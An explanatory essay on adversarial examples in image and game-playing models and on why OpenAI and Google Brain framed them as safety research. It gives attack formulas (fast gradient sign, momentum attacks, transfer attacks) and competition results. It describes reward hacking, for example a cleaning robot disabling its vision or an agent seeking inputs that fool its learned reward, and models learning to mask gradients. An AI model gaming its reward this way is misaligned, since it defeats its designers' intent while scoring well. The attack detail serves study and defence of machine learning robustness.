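# Adversarial examples as an early AI safety priority at OpenAI and Google Brain, and why alignment researchers moved away from them

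## What are adversarial examples, and who was studying them in 2016?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake. In the standard illustration, an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then changes the photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, in a pattern calculated from the network, and the network labels the result a gibbon with high confidence.

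Between about 2016 and 2018, much of the best-known work on adversarial examples came from Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and from OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI presented the work as part of AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. Many researchers in alignment, the branch of safety that tries to make systems pursue the aims their designers intend, later saw adversarial examples as a separate problem.

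The term "adversarial example" has a narrow sense, which fits the panda, and a wider one. In his keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow says he coined the term while helping to write the first paper on the subject, where it meant an image with a small perturbation added. By then he preferred the wider sense, which he and his co-authors had introduced in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). In that sense, the attacker does not have to start from a clean image or keep the change small. Goodfellow's example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The attack does not have to succeed either, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. In many papers, the term still has only the narrow sense.

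### The first two papers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published the first paper on adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in 2013. They started with an image the network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated one with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one figure, the network AlexNet labels a whole column of altered photographs, chosen at random, "ostrich".

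Random noise reduced accuracy far less than calculated changes did. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly when noise made the digits hardly readable. Calculated changes roughly a sixteenth the size of that noise reduced accuracy to zero.

The other surprise was transfer: an example built against one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made with minimal changes to fool one network produced only a 5.9% error rate on a network trained on the other half. When the changes were about 50% larger, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the same strength gave about 3%. So the weakness was at least partly shared between networks. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" scattered densely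 through the space of possible images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite. On their account the cause is that networks behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. Designers favour near-linear components because they are easy to train. If that is the cause, an attacker does not need a slow search. One step in the right direction should do, and the paper introduced such a step under the name fast gradient sign method:

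x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

- x is the original image, written as a long list of numbers, and x' is the altered image.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. It depends on the network's parameters, the image and the label.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value it gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value rises a little.
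- sign discards the rate and keeps the direction, +1 or −1.
- ε (epsilon) is the size of the step, the same for every pixel value.

The method therefore moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever increases the network's error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both this method and a variant that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong label. In the variant, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25, a network that misread about 1% of ordinary test digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones.

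### Why many tiny changes add up

A hypothetical example illustrates the linear argument. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear model calculates a score for "gibbon" by multiplying each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The attacker raises each number that has a positive weight by 0.007 and lowers each number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.007 = 0.00007 to the score, but all 150,528 changes together add about 10.5.

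If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift instead, the shifts are just as large, but most of them cancel. The total typically grows with the number of inputs' square root, which is about 388 here, so the score moves by roughly 388 × 0.00007, or 0.03. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a starting score of −5 means a 0.7% chance of "gibbon". The attacker's shifts raise that to 99.6%, while the random ones leave it at 0.7%.

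This arithmetic explains why testing a model with random noise reveals little about its weaknesses. It may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so shifting an input in a direction that fools one tends to fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by giving examples built against a deep network to two simpler models. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a much less linear model did so 54.3% of the time.

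Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out gaps in the argument. The ordinary score is also a sum over all the inputs, so if it grows with their number as fast as the attacker's contribution does, the ratio between them stays the same and high dimension doesn't explain adversarial examples. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, and the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier were no less visible than before. (Enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding detail, so this tests resolution more than dimension in general.) Their second case, which is harder to answer, used two artificial classes of image. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier separated the classes perfectly and had no adversarial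 examples. To change its answer, they had to turn the black half white, at which point a human would change the label too. So linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation is that a model's boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data, without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

The linear account also has trouble explaining why attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, beat the single-step fast gradient sign method. On a truly linear model, the extra steps would gain nothing. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make this point in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where they review rival theories and find no consensus, more than a decade after the first paper on adversarial examples. Their own explanation is geometric. They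 propose that the set of images a network confidently assigns to "cat" fills nearly all the dimensions of image space, so every other image lies close to it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead blame the way networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, which lets an attacker set off many small interferences at once. In toy models, they showed that packing and robustness each affect the other, but in a real image network they could only show that making the network more robust seemed to reduce the packing.

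### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether a model is secure depends on what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model is a set of assumptions about these three things.

Researchers usually distinguish between untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants any error, and targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular one. Someone trying to enter a building by fooling a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the system must mistake them for a person with access.

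A white-box attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker does not, and may only be able to send inputs and see the answers. Withholding the model gives limited protection, because the attacker can train a substitute, perhaps by copying the target's answers, and rely on adversarial examples for the substitute transferring to the target. The term "black-box" is also loose. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that even a supposedly ignorant attacker knows what task the system performs, and so roughly what data its designers trained it on.

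Most papers in this literature define what the attacker can do using a norm, a fixed mathematical measure of size. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size by that measure stays below a set limit. The fast gradient sign method uses the maximum norm, written L∞, which measures the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the so-called L0 norm counts how many values changed. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, explain that without a limit, an attacker could paint a yield symbol over a stop sign, which would change the correct answer without fooling the model. With a small enough limit, the altered image keeps the label of the original, so researchers can score millions of attacks without asking a person to look at each one.

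Real attackers don't have to respect any such limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe attackers with different degrees of freedom. The most restricted attacker is given an image and may make only changes that no human could detect. Others may make any change that preserves the content, or submit any input that would not arouse suspicion. The least restricted may submit anything. Who moves first also matters. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train on the method's output and usually wins. Most papers study the harder case, in which the defender must finalize the model before the attacker chooses how to attack it.

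### Training against the worst case

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on correctly labelled attacks against it. In the 2014 version, the training objective gave equal weight to ordinary images and fast-gradient-sign versions of them, which the researchers kept regenerating as the model changed. The error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Adding random noise to the training images instead barely helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%, as expected from the coin-toss arithmetic.

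Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its general form:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label of image x, and δ for the perturbation. S is the set of perturbations the threat model allows, for instance all those whose largest change is at most ε. The attacker solves the inner problem of finding the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss for a given image and model. The defender solves the outer problem of choosing parameters that keep the loss low despite such perturbations. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only the zero perturbation.

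If the loss at the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no allowed attack on that image succeeds. This guarantee covers only perturbations in S. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers substitute the best attack they have, and the model may learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to a stronger one. The fast gradient sign method gives a crude, one-step estimate of the maximum. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one. Most of the other defences of the period failed outright against attackers who knew about them.

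### Accident, security and misalignment

Adversarial examples are hard to place among the kinds of failure that safety researchers distinguish, three of which can be illustrated with a self-driving car. If its designers trained the sign reader only on clear daylight photographs, and it misses a stop sign half covered in snow, that is an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. If someone puts stickers on the sign so that the car reads it as "yield", that is a security failure, because it takes an adversary. If the car drives through stop signs wherever it detects no camera, because its training rewarded short journeys, that is misalignment. The system is pursuing an aim its designers did not intend, even though it reads every sign correctly.

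### The people

Security researchers had worked on evasion for years before the panda example. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Work on malware followed, where the altered program must still run. Biggio's group published gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013, before Szegedy's group did later that year, though Goodfellow describes the two efforts as concurrent. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that much of the later research on defences against small perturbations developed without close contact with this older field.

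Few people in deep learning laboratories studied adversarial examples, and they moved between employers. Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, went on to co-found OpenAI. Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal for that paper and at Google for the 2014 one. He was at OpenAI by July 2016, when he published a study of printed adversarial photographs with Alexey Kurakin and Samy Bengio of Google Brain. He co-wrote OpenAI's February 2017 post, and by mid-2018 his papers listed Google Brain as his employer. Nicolas Papernot, who also co-wrote the post, was a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University for most of these years. Nicholas Carlini was listed under Google Brain for his talk of 16 October 2018, *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*.

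This group overlapped with the people associated with safety. When *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, Amodei and Olah were at Google Brain and their co-author Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI by June 2017, while Olah was still at Google Brain in early 2018. In September 2018 Christiano joined Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Carlini and Goodfellow, all then at Google Brain, on a paper about unrestricted adversarial examples. These are inputs, made by any method, that a human would judge unambiguous but the model gets wrong.

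## Why did OpenAI and Google Brain call this work safety research?

OpenAI described work on adversarial examples as safety research in a blog post on 24 February 2017. Google Brain is less closely tied to that label. Its researchers led a June 2016 research agenda that includes adversarial examples as a small part, and Goodfellow argued for a closer link between adversarial examples and safety in a December 2017 talk, when he was back at Google. The agenda, the post and the talk give different reasons for treating the topic as safety research, some better than others.

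### A small place in the 2016 agenda

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking:** the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
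- **Scalable oversight:** the robot must decide what to throw away, but cannot ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** while experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** the robot cleans an office with methods it learned on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking, one of its five problems, rather than as a separate problem. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. One of the six causes the paper lists is "abstract rewards". A useful robot would need a reward for something like tidiness, which no programmer can write down as a formula. A neural network might have to learn this reward from examples, and neural networks are vulnerable to what the paper calls "adversarial counterexamples".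 If the learned reward is far too high for even one kind of input, an agent that maximizes reward has an incentive to produce that input.

Ordinary testing would not catch this. Suppose a network scores room arrangements for tidiness, and its scores are sensible except for one arrangement in a million, which gets an absurdly high score. An engineer who checks 1,000 random arrangements has about a 0.1% chance of finding a bad one. A robot that tries ten million random arrangements during training will almost certainly find one, and it will keep returning to it because no other arrangement earns as much reward. In his 2018 keynote, Goodfellow similarly said that human attackers can search for a single input that causes a mistake and then send it every time. The robot would find its input through ordinary training, without an attacker.

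As a remedy, Amodei and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on adversarial examples, including adversarial training, but they add that this can address only "a subset" of reward hacking. It would not help with the robot that disables its vision. That robot's reward network could work perfectly and still reward a black image, because the designers asked for images without visible mess.

The paper treats deliberate attacks by people separately, under "security" in a closing list of related problems that also includes privacy and fairness. A footnote gives the example of a criminal trying to fool a face-recognition system. By this classification, the same kind of flaw in a neural network is a security problem if someone exploits it by putting stickers on a stop sign, and a safety problem if a robot stumbles on it in its reward network.

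Amodei and colleagues do not mention adversarial examples in their section on distributional shift, where a reader might expect them. Goodfellow's keynote does connect the two, on the grounds that an attacker deliberately shifts the test data towards unusual inputs. Amodei and colleagues may have left adversarial examples out because the methods they review in that section are mostly for changes that nobody designed. Reweighting the training data, for example, works only if the new inputs are distributed much like the old ones, and an attacker has no reason to keep them that way.

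Olah (2016) announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and Christiano and Greg Brockman announced it for OpenAI in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). Both posts list the five problems without mentioning adversarial examples. Goodfellow was not an author of the paper, though he is thanked in the acknowledgements for discussions.

### OpenAI's claim in February 2017

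In a post eight months later, OpenAI called adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on" because they were "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term, and because fixing them was hard enough to need a serious research effort. OpenAI thus described the topic as both security and safety in the same sentence. The wording recalls the title of the 2016 paper, but the post and the paper have no author in common. Five of the post's six authors, all except Jack Clark, had just published a paper together on attacks against game-playing agents.

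The post also argues differently from Amodei and colleagues, without discussing learned reward functions. In a short section on the "traction" that adversarial examples give on AI safety, it says that people usually think of the field's hardest problems, such as how to make agents far more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms can already behave in ways nobody intended. The post ends by asking machine learning researchers to help close the gap between what designers intend and what algorithms do.

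The short passage can support two separate arguments. One is that adversarial examples show unintended behaviour already happens, and the other is that working on them prepares researchers for a harder problem.

### Unintended behaviour in simple systems

Adversarial examples show that a system can do something its designers did not want without being very intelligent or making long-term plans. They also show that a system can have this problem even when it scores well on tests.

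A classifier only outputs labels, though, and the safety problems in the 2016 paper mostly concern agents, which take actions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked the policies of game-playing agents. A policy is the part of an agent that chooses its actions. Each policy was a neural network that received the last four screens of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output a preference for each possible move. The games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

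They trained the policies with three algorithms that were standard at the time. DQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring and always takes the action with the highest estimate. TRPO and A3C instead learn a probability for each action. TRPO limits how much the policy can change in one update, and A3C runs many learners in parallel. For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies and attacked up to three of the best.

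They attacked the policies with the fast gradient sign method. A game screen has no correct label, so they assumed the policy's preferred move was the right one and calculated the small change to the screen that would push the policy away from it. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 often cut the agent's score by half or more. All three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN more than the other two.

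Concentrating the same total change on a few pixels hurt the agent's performance even more. The input has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 values, so a change averaging 0.001 per value adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In one Pong example, the optimal change of this size drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

The attacker did not need access to the policy either. Attacks calculated on a different policy for the same game worked, though less well. In most games they still lowered scores significantly even when that policy had been trained with a different algorithm. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently found the same weakness in an A3C agent playing Pong.

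These experiments extended the existence proof from wrong labels to wrong actions, which is how OpenAI's post used them. As evidence about safety, they were limited. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, so rounding would normally erase it, and an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car in a similar way, but they did not test this. The attacks also changed only what the agents saw. The reward was still the real game score, so the experiments did not test the 2016 worry about flaws in a learned reward. Huang and colleagues wrote about malicious adversaries and did not use the word "safety" in their paper.

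A more general weakness of the existence proof is that "unintended behaviour" covers every software bug. Amodei gave arguably better examples in an interview, *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). He described speech recognisers that work well on clear American speech but terribly on accents or background noise, and a Google photo system that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Neither failure needed an attacker, and the photo system's failure did real harm.

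It's also unclear how much adversarial examples reveal about what a network has learned. An online essay, *Deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples*, argues that any model built mostly from linear units will have them if it draws a boundary in a high-dimensional space and makes any errors. If so, adversarial examples mainly show that a model's error rate is above zero, which nobody doubted. Tanay and Griffin's classifier without adversarial examples is consistent with this view because it separated its two classes perfectly.

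### A small problem to practise on

In 2017, nobody could experiment on an agent far more intelligent than a person, but anyone with a graphics card could attack an image classifier and measure how often the attack worked. Amodei said in his interview that he wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which researchers guess that a system has some problem, test it, find that they were partly right and try again. He hoped that work on present problems would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues". He was talking about the problems in his paper, such as reward hacking, so applying his reasoning to adversarial examples is an inference, but OpenAI's remark that researchers could address them in the short term suggests a similar motive.

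The same OpenAI post has a good example of what this kind of practice can teach in gradient masking, a kind of defence that fails. Most attacks use the model's gradient to work out how to change an image. Suppose a model stops reporting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the attacker has no gradient to use. But the model still mislabels every image it mislabelled before, and the attacker can find such images by attacking a substitute model that does have a gradient.

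Huang and colleagues had the same problem with DQN. A DQN policy always outputs its single best action, so its gradient is zero for almost every input. To calculate attacks, they converted the network's estimates of each action's value into probabilities.

The post reported that the two leading defences of the time hid the gradient by accident. These were adversarial training and defensive distillation, which trains a model on the probabilities that an earlier model produced. Attacks transferred from another model often succeeded against these defences where direct attacks failed. Models seemed to learn to hide the gradient fairly easily when their training rewarded them for resisting attacks without specifying how. The post did not compare this with reward hacking, but the resemblance is close, because the model does well on the measure and keeps the flaw that the measure was meant to detect.

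Practice is useful only if the lessons carry over to the harder problem, and Goodfellow had doubts about the standard exercise. In his December 2017 talk, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017), he told alignment researchers that small perturbations under the maximum norm "are not the real problem" and that, for alignment, they should study the inputs that a reward-maximizing agent will actually visit. By his account, the problem that researchers could easily measure was different from the one that mattered for alignment. In the same talk, he presented two new defences for image classifiers, with results on standard image collections.

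### Learned parts inside larger systems

Goodfellow's main point in the talk was that anyone who wants alignment to guarantee safety "probably" has to solve adversarial robustness first, which is how well a model performs on inputs chosen to make it fail. He gave the talk at a workshop on aligned AI during NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It contains the fullest version of the component argument, that future systems will depend on learned parts and that those parts can be fooled.

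Goodfellow defined alignment as learning and respecting human preferences. By that definition, object recognition is already a form of alignment, because a classifier learns how people prefer to categorize images. Researchers were starting to train agents with reward from a model of human preferences, and OpenAI had taught a simulated figure to do a backflip this way. Goodfellow accepted that this made reinforcement learning work better but doubted that it made it robust. He said that reward maximizing puts a system's building blocks in "exactly the same situation as adversarial attack", because an agent that maximizes a learned estimate of human approval is doing what an attacker does when searching for the image that a network rates most highly as an airplane.

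Goodfellow also considered two ways around this problem. Instead of maximizing, an agent could produce things similar to what people had liked before. This is easier but still goes wrong. One image generator of the time had learned that cats are furry animals with symbols floating beside them, presumably because so many cat pictures online have captions. An agent could also hold back whenever it was unsure what people wanted, as some alignment proposals required. That fails if the agent is confidently wrong, and models are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs they classify correctly.

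The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on the conference, names the talk as a favourite and summarizes the danger that an advanced agent "could inadvertently seek out adversarial examples for its reward function".

This is the strongest of the three arguments because it explains why what looks like a security problem could cause an accident without an attacker, and it identifies the part of the system at risk. It also fits what researchers later measured in over-optimised reward models, the learned models that score another system's behaviour during training.

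"Exactly the same situation" overstates the similarity, though. An attacker with the model's parameters can change any pixel directly, while a cleaning robot can only move objects around and look at the result, so many of the inputs that would fool its reward network may be out of its reach. The danger depends on which inputs the agent can produce and how hard it searches for ones that fool the network.

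The strength of the component argument also depends on what the learned part is for. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses this for "helper" models that assist in training or checking a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper's output is its training signal, or if it understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if its goal has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that inspects a network for hidden goals. The argument is therefore strongest for learned rewards and weaker for some kinds of monitoring.

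Robustness also may not have to come first. Amodei and colleagues had listed other ways to protect a reward function, such as capping the reward or combining several reward functions, though they expected each to have gaps. Goodfellow himself said that alignment might not be the only route to safety, or the best one. He mentioned rules based on low impact or reversibility, which would not require a model of human values.

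### An audience that distrusted speculation

People at OpenAI and Google Brain may also have called this work safety research because it gave them a way to discuss safety that their colleagues would respect. In 2016, many machine learning researchers thought of AI safety as speculation about superintelligence, but adversarial examples could be studied with equations and repeatable experiments.

There is good evidence that Olah, Christiano and Amodei wanted something like this when they wrote the 2016 paper. Olah wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Brockman noted that many researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. Amodei told an interviewer that he had looked for a "middle space" between a scattered technical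 literature and the warnings about smarter-than-human AI from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Amodei was pleased with the response. Oren Etzioni, an outspoken critic of long-term worries about AI, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei said that critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, and that his paper posed problems "where you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". Conn, who introduced the interview, had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and said researchers there insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

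These statements are about concrete safety problems in general. Applying them to OpenAI's 2017 post is a plausible inference, because the post draws the same contrast between distant problems and present-day algorithms. But none of these documents shows that anyone picked adversarial examples for their respectability, and there is a simpler explanation. Goodfellow had worked on the subject since 2013, so when he joined a laboratory whose stated goal was "safe, widely distributed AI", he had good reason to explain how his existing research served that goal. The post was also partly a job advertisement, inviting readers who wanted to work on adversarial examples to consider joining OpenAI.

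"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by contrast, seems to have grown out of an interest in safety that led to a search for tractable problems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks from advanced technology, supported co-author Christiano through a research grant. While co-author Amodei was still at the Chinese technology company Baidu, he was also a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, which interviewed him and two other co-authors, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about research goals that industry was neglecting.

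Goodfellow described his work differently to different audiences. In September 2017, he gave an overview at a workshop on adversarial machine learning, and its title, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, did not mention safety (Goodfellow, 2017). At NIPS that December, he spoke at both the security and alignment workshops and showed both audiences the same four-step history of the field, from spam filters to the fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow, 2017, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*). In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, where he corrected popular misconceptions about the subject, he gave two reasons to study it: avoiding security problems and giving algorithms a more accurate understanding of their tasks.

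The safety label could still have been sincere. The alignment talk made a substantive argument about reward-maximizing agents, and the 2016 paper had already classed the same flaw as a safety or a security problem, depending on what exploits it. The label was also loosely defined. Catherine Olsson, who commented on drafts of the alignment talk, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that AI safety is "definitely not one field" and is, if anything, a community of people who like to use the phrase.

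People who cared about long-term safety welcomed the work but still called it security. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2017) reported on printed adversarial photographs and attacks on game-playing agents in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, and thought attackers were still ahead of defenders. The institute's report on NIPS that December found near-term AI safety had become mainstream, and credited Goodfellow with making the case that machine learning security mattered for long-term AI safety.

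## What software, competitions and benchmarks came out of it?

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and several universities produced a software library called CleverHans, a metric called UAR, and three competitions, one of which apparently never got past its warm-up. Most of this was an attempt to test defences more reliably. A model may survive an attack because the attack is weak rather than because the model is robust, and the researchers who proposed a defence often chose and coded the attacks on it themselves.

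### CleverHans

CleverHans, a free library of standard attacks, is named after a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic. Goodfellow said in his 2018 keynote that the horse had actually learned to read the questioner's body language, and that machine learning models also often get the right answer for the wrong reason.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2016) gives two uses for the library. Developers can generate attacks for adversarial training, and researchers can test their defences with the same code as everyone else. Suppose one laboratory reports 80% accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack and another reports 60%. If the first laboratory ran the attack for five steps and the second for a hundred, the second model may be more robust despite its lower score. Using the same code and settings makes the two scores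 easier to compare.

Version 2.1.0, released in 2018, had eleven attacks. Four are close relatives: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method (which repeats it in small steps), projected gradient descent (which does the same from many starting points) and a version with momentum. Another four look for the smallest change that causes an error, including the numerical search from the 2013 paper and a slower but powerful search by Carlini and David Wagner. One attack changes the few pixels with the most influence on the target label, and another makes the network's internal representation of an image resemble that of a different image. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by trying small random changes, so it can work on some models that hide their gradient. The only defence included was adversarial training.

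The maintainers raised the first digit of the version number whenever a bug fix changed a benchmark result. They asked researchers to compare only results from versions with the same first digit, and to report the version, the attacks and every setting they used.

A fixed list of attacks can't test a model against an attack that nobody has written yet, so Papernot and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that, with CleverHans, researchers could be assured that high accuracy on a benchmark meant a robust model. Kurakin and Goodfellow, who both helped write CleverHans, made a similar point with other colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). They wrote that even a suite of attacks is not enough if the person proposing the defence prepared the suite in advance.

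The library moved from OpenAI to Google, as Goodfellow did. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists it under OpenAI's GitHub account, with Goodfellow and Papernot as maintainers. By 2018 it was under the account of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. The report on version 2.1.0 had 26 authors from 17 institutions. RobustBench, a later public leaderboard, compares defences using its own standard set of attacks, AutoAttack.

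### The 2017 competition at NIPS

Google Brain ran its competition from July to October 2017 as part of that year's NIPS conference. Independent teams wrote the attacks and wanted them to succeed, so the competition tested defences more realistically than researchers do when they test their own.

Kurakin and colleagues also argued that as AI systems become more powerful, attackers could use similar weaknesses to "compromise and control" them, so robustness to adversarial examples is "an important part of the AI safety problem". This is a security argument with higher stakes, and it does not depend on Goodfellow's point about agents that fool their own reward models.

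Entrants could submit an untargeted attack, a targeted attack or a defence. Attackers could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer. The organisers collected 5,000 new images, kept them secret, and let attackers change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Then they ran every attack against every defence. An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each attacked image it labelled correctly. An entry's final score was the share of available points it earned.

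The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks.

Its attack dealt with a weakness of transfer. A single gradient step is often too crude to fool a model, but many small steps can fit an image so closely to one model that it no longer fools others. The method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total:

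g' = μ·g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x' = x + α·sign(g')

- g is the running total before the step and g' the total after it.
- μ sets how much of the old total carries over.
- ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Dividing by it keeps one steep step from swamping the others.
- α is the step size, which is the limit ε divided by the number of steps.

In the untargeted track, the team took ten steps with μ set to 1, so gradients from earlier steps kept their full weight. It calculated the gradients on eight models combined, expecting that an image that fools many models will probably fool an unfamiliar one. The attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time. Targeted attacks transferred much less well, and the winning targeted entry succeeded 40.2% of the time.

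The winning defence used a second neural network, a denoiser, to predict the attacker's perturbation and subtract it from each image before classification. The team trained the denoiser so that one of the classifier's last layers would produce similar outputs for the cleaned image and the original, unattacked image, rather than training it to match the two images pixel by pixel. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and the team trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack.

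After the competition, the organisers also calculated how each defence did against the single attack that hurt it most:

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser (Tsinghua) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Runner-up | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Entry with the best worst case | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The baseline came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which proposed training a model on attacks calculated on several other models. The paper notes the same gap between the winner's average and worst-case results.

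If the organisers had ranked defences by their worst case, the 24th-placed entry would have won. The averages look good partly because many of the attacks were weak. About half of the untargeted entries did worse than the organisers' fast gradient sign baseline, which fooled the defences only 34.6% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that denoising defences had failed against attackers who knew about them. The competition's attackers could not know which defences they would face, so the top score is little evidence of how the denoiser would have done against an attacker who knew about it.

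### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

The next year's competition let attackers query the models. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, including Kurakin and Papernot, argued in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) that it was much easier to defend against generic attacks than against attacks designed for a particular model. In their competition, an attack could send a model up to 1,000 inputs per image but received only the label the model chose.

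The scoring also changed. For each image, the organisers found the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that any of the five best attacks needed to fool the model. A model's score was the median of these distances, so defences scored higher if they forced attackers to make larger changes.

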